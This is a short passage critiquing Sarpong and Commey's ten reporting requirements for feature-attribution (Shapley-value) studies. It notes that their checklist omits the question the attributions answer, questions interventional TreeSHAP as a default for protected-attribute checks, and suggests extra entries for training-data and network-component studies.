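One of their sample reports shows that this can be brief. It covers a credit-risk model with 14 features, names the interventional value function and a background of 1,000 training cases, and warns that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

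The most important omission from Sarpong and Commey's ten requirements is a statement of the question that the credits are meant to answer, even though they want readers to be able to judge whether an attribution suits the user's question. The sample report could meet all ten requirements and still mislead someone who wants to know whether the model's output reveals a protected attribute. Sarpong and Commey also recommend interventional TreeSHAP as the default for tabular data, which is sensible for debugging but not for checking whether the output reveals a protected attribute.

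The checklist would need different entries for the other two kinds of player. A study of training data should specify the learning algorithm, the score, the validation cases and how it handles very small subsets. A study of network components should specify the ablation rule, the prompts that supply replacement values, and whether later components recompute their outputs after an ablation.
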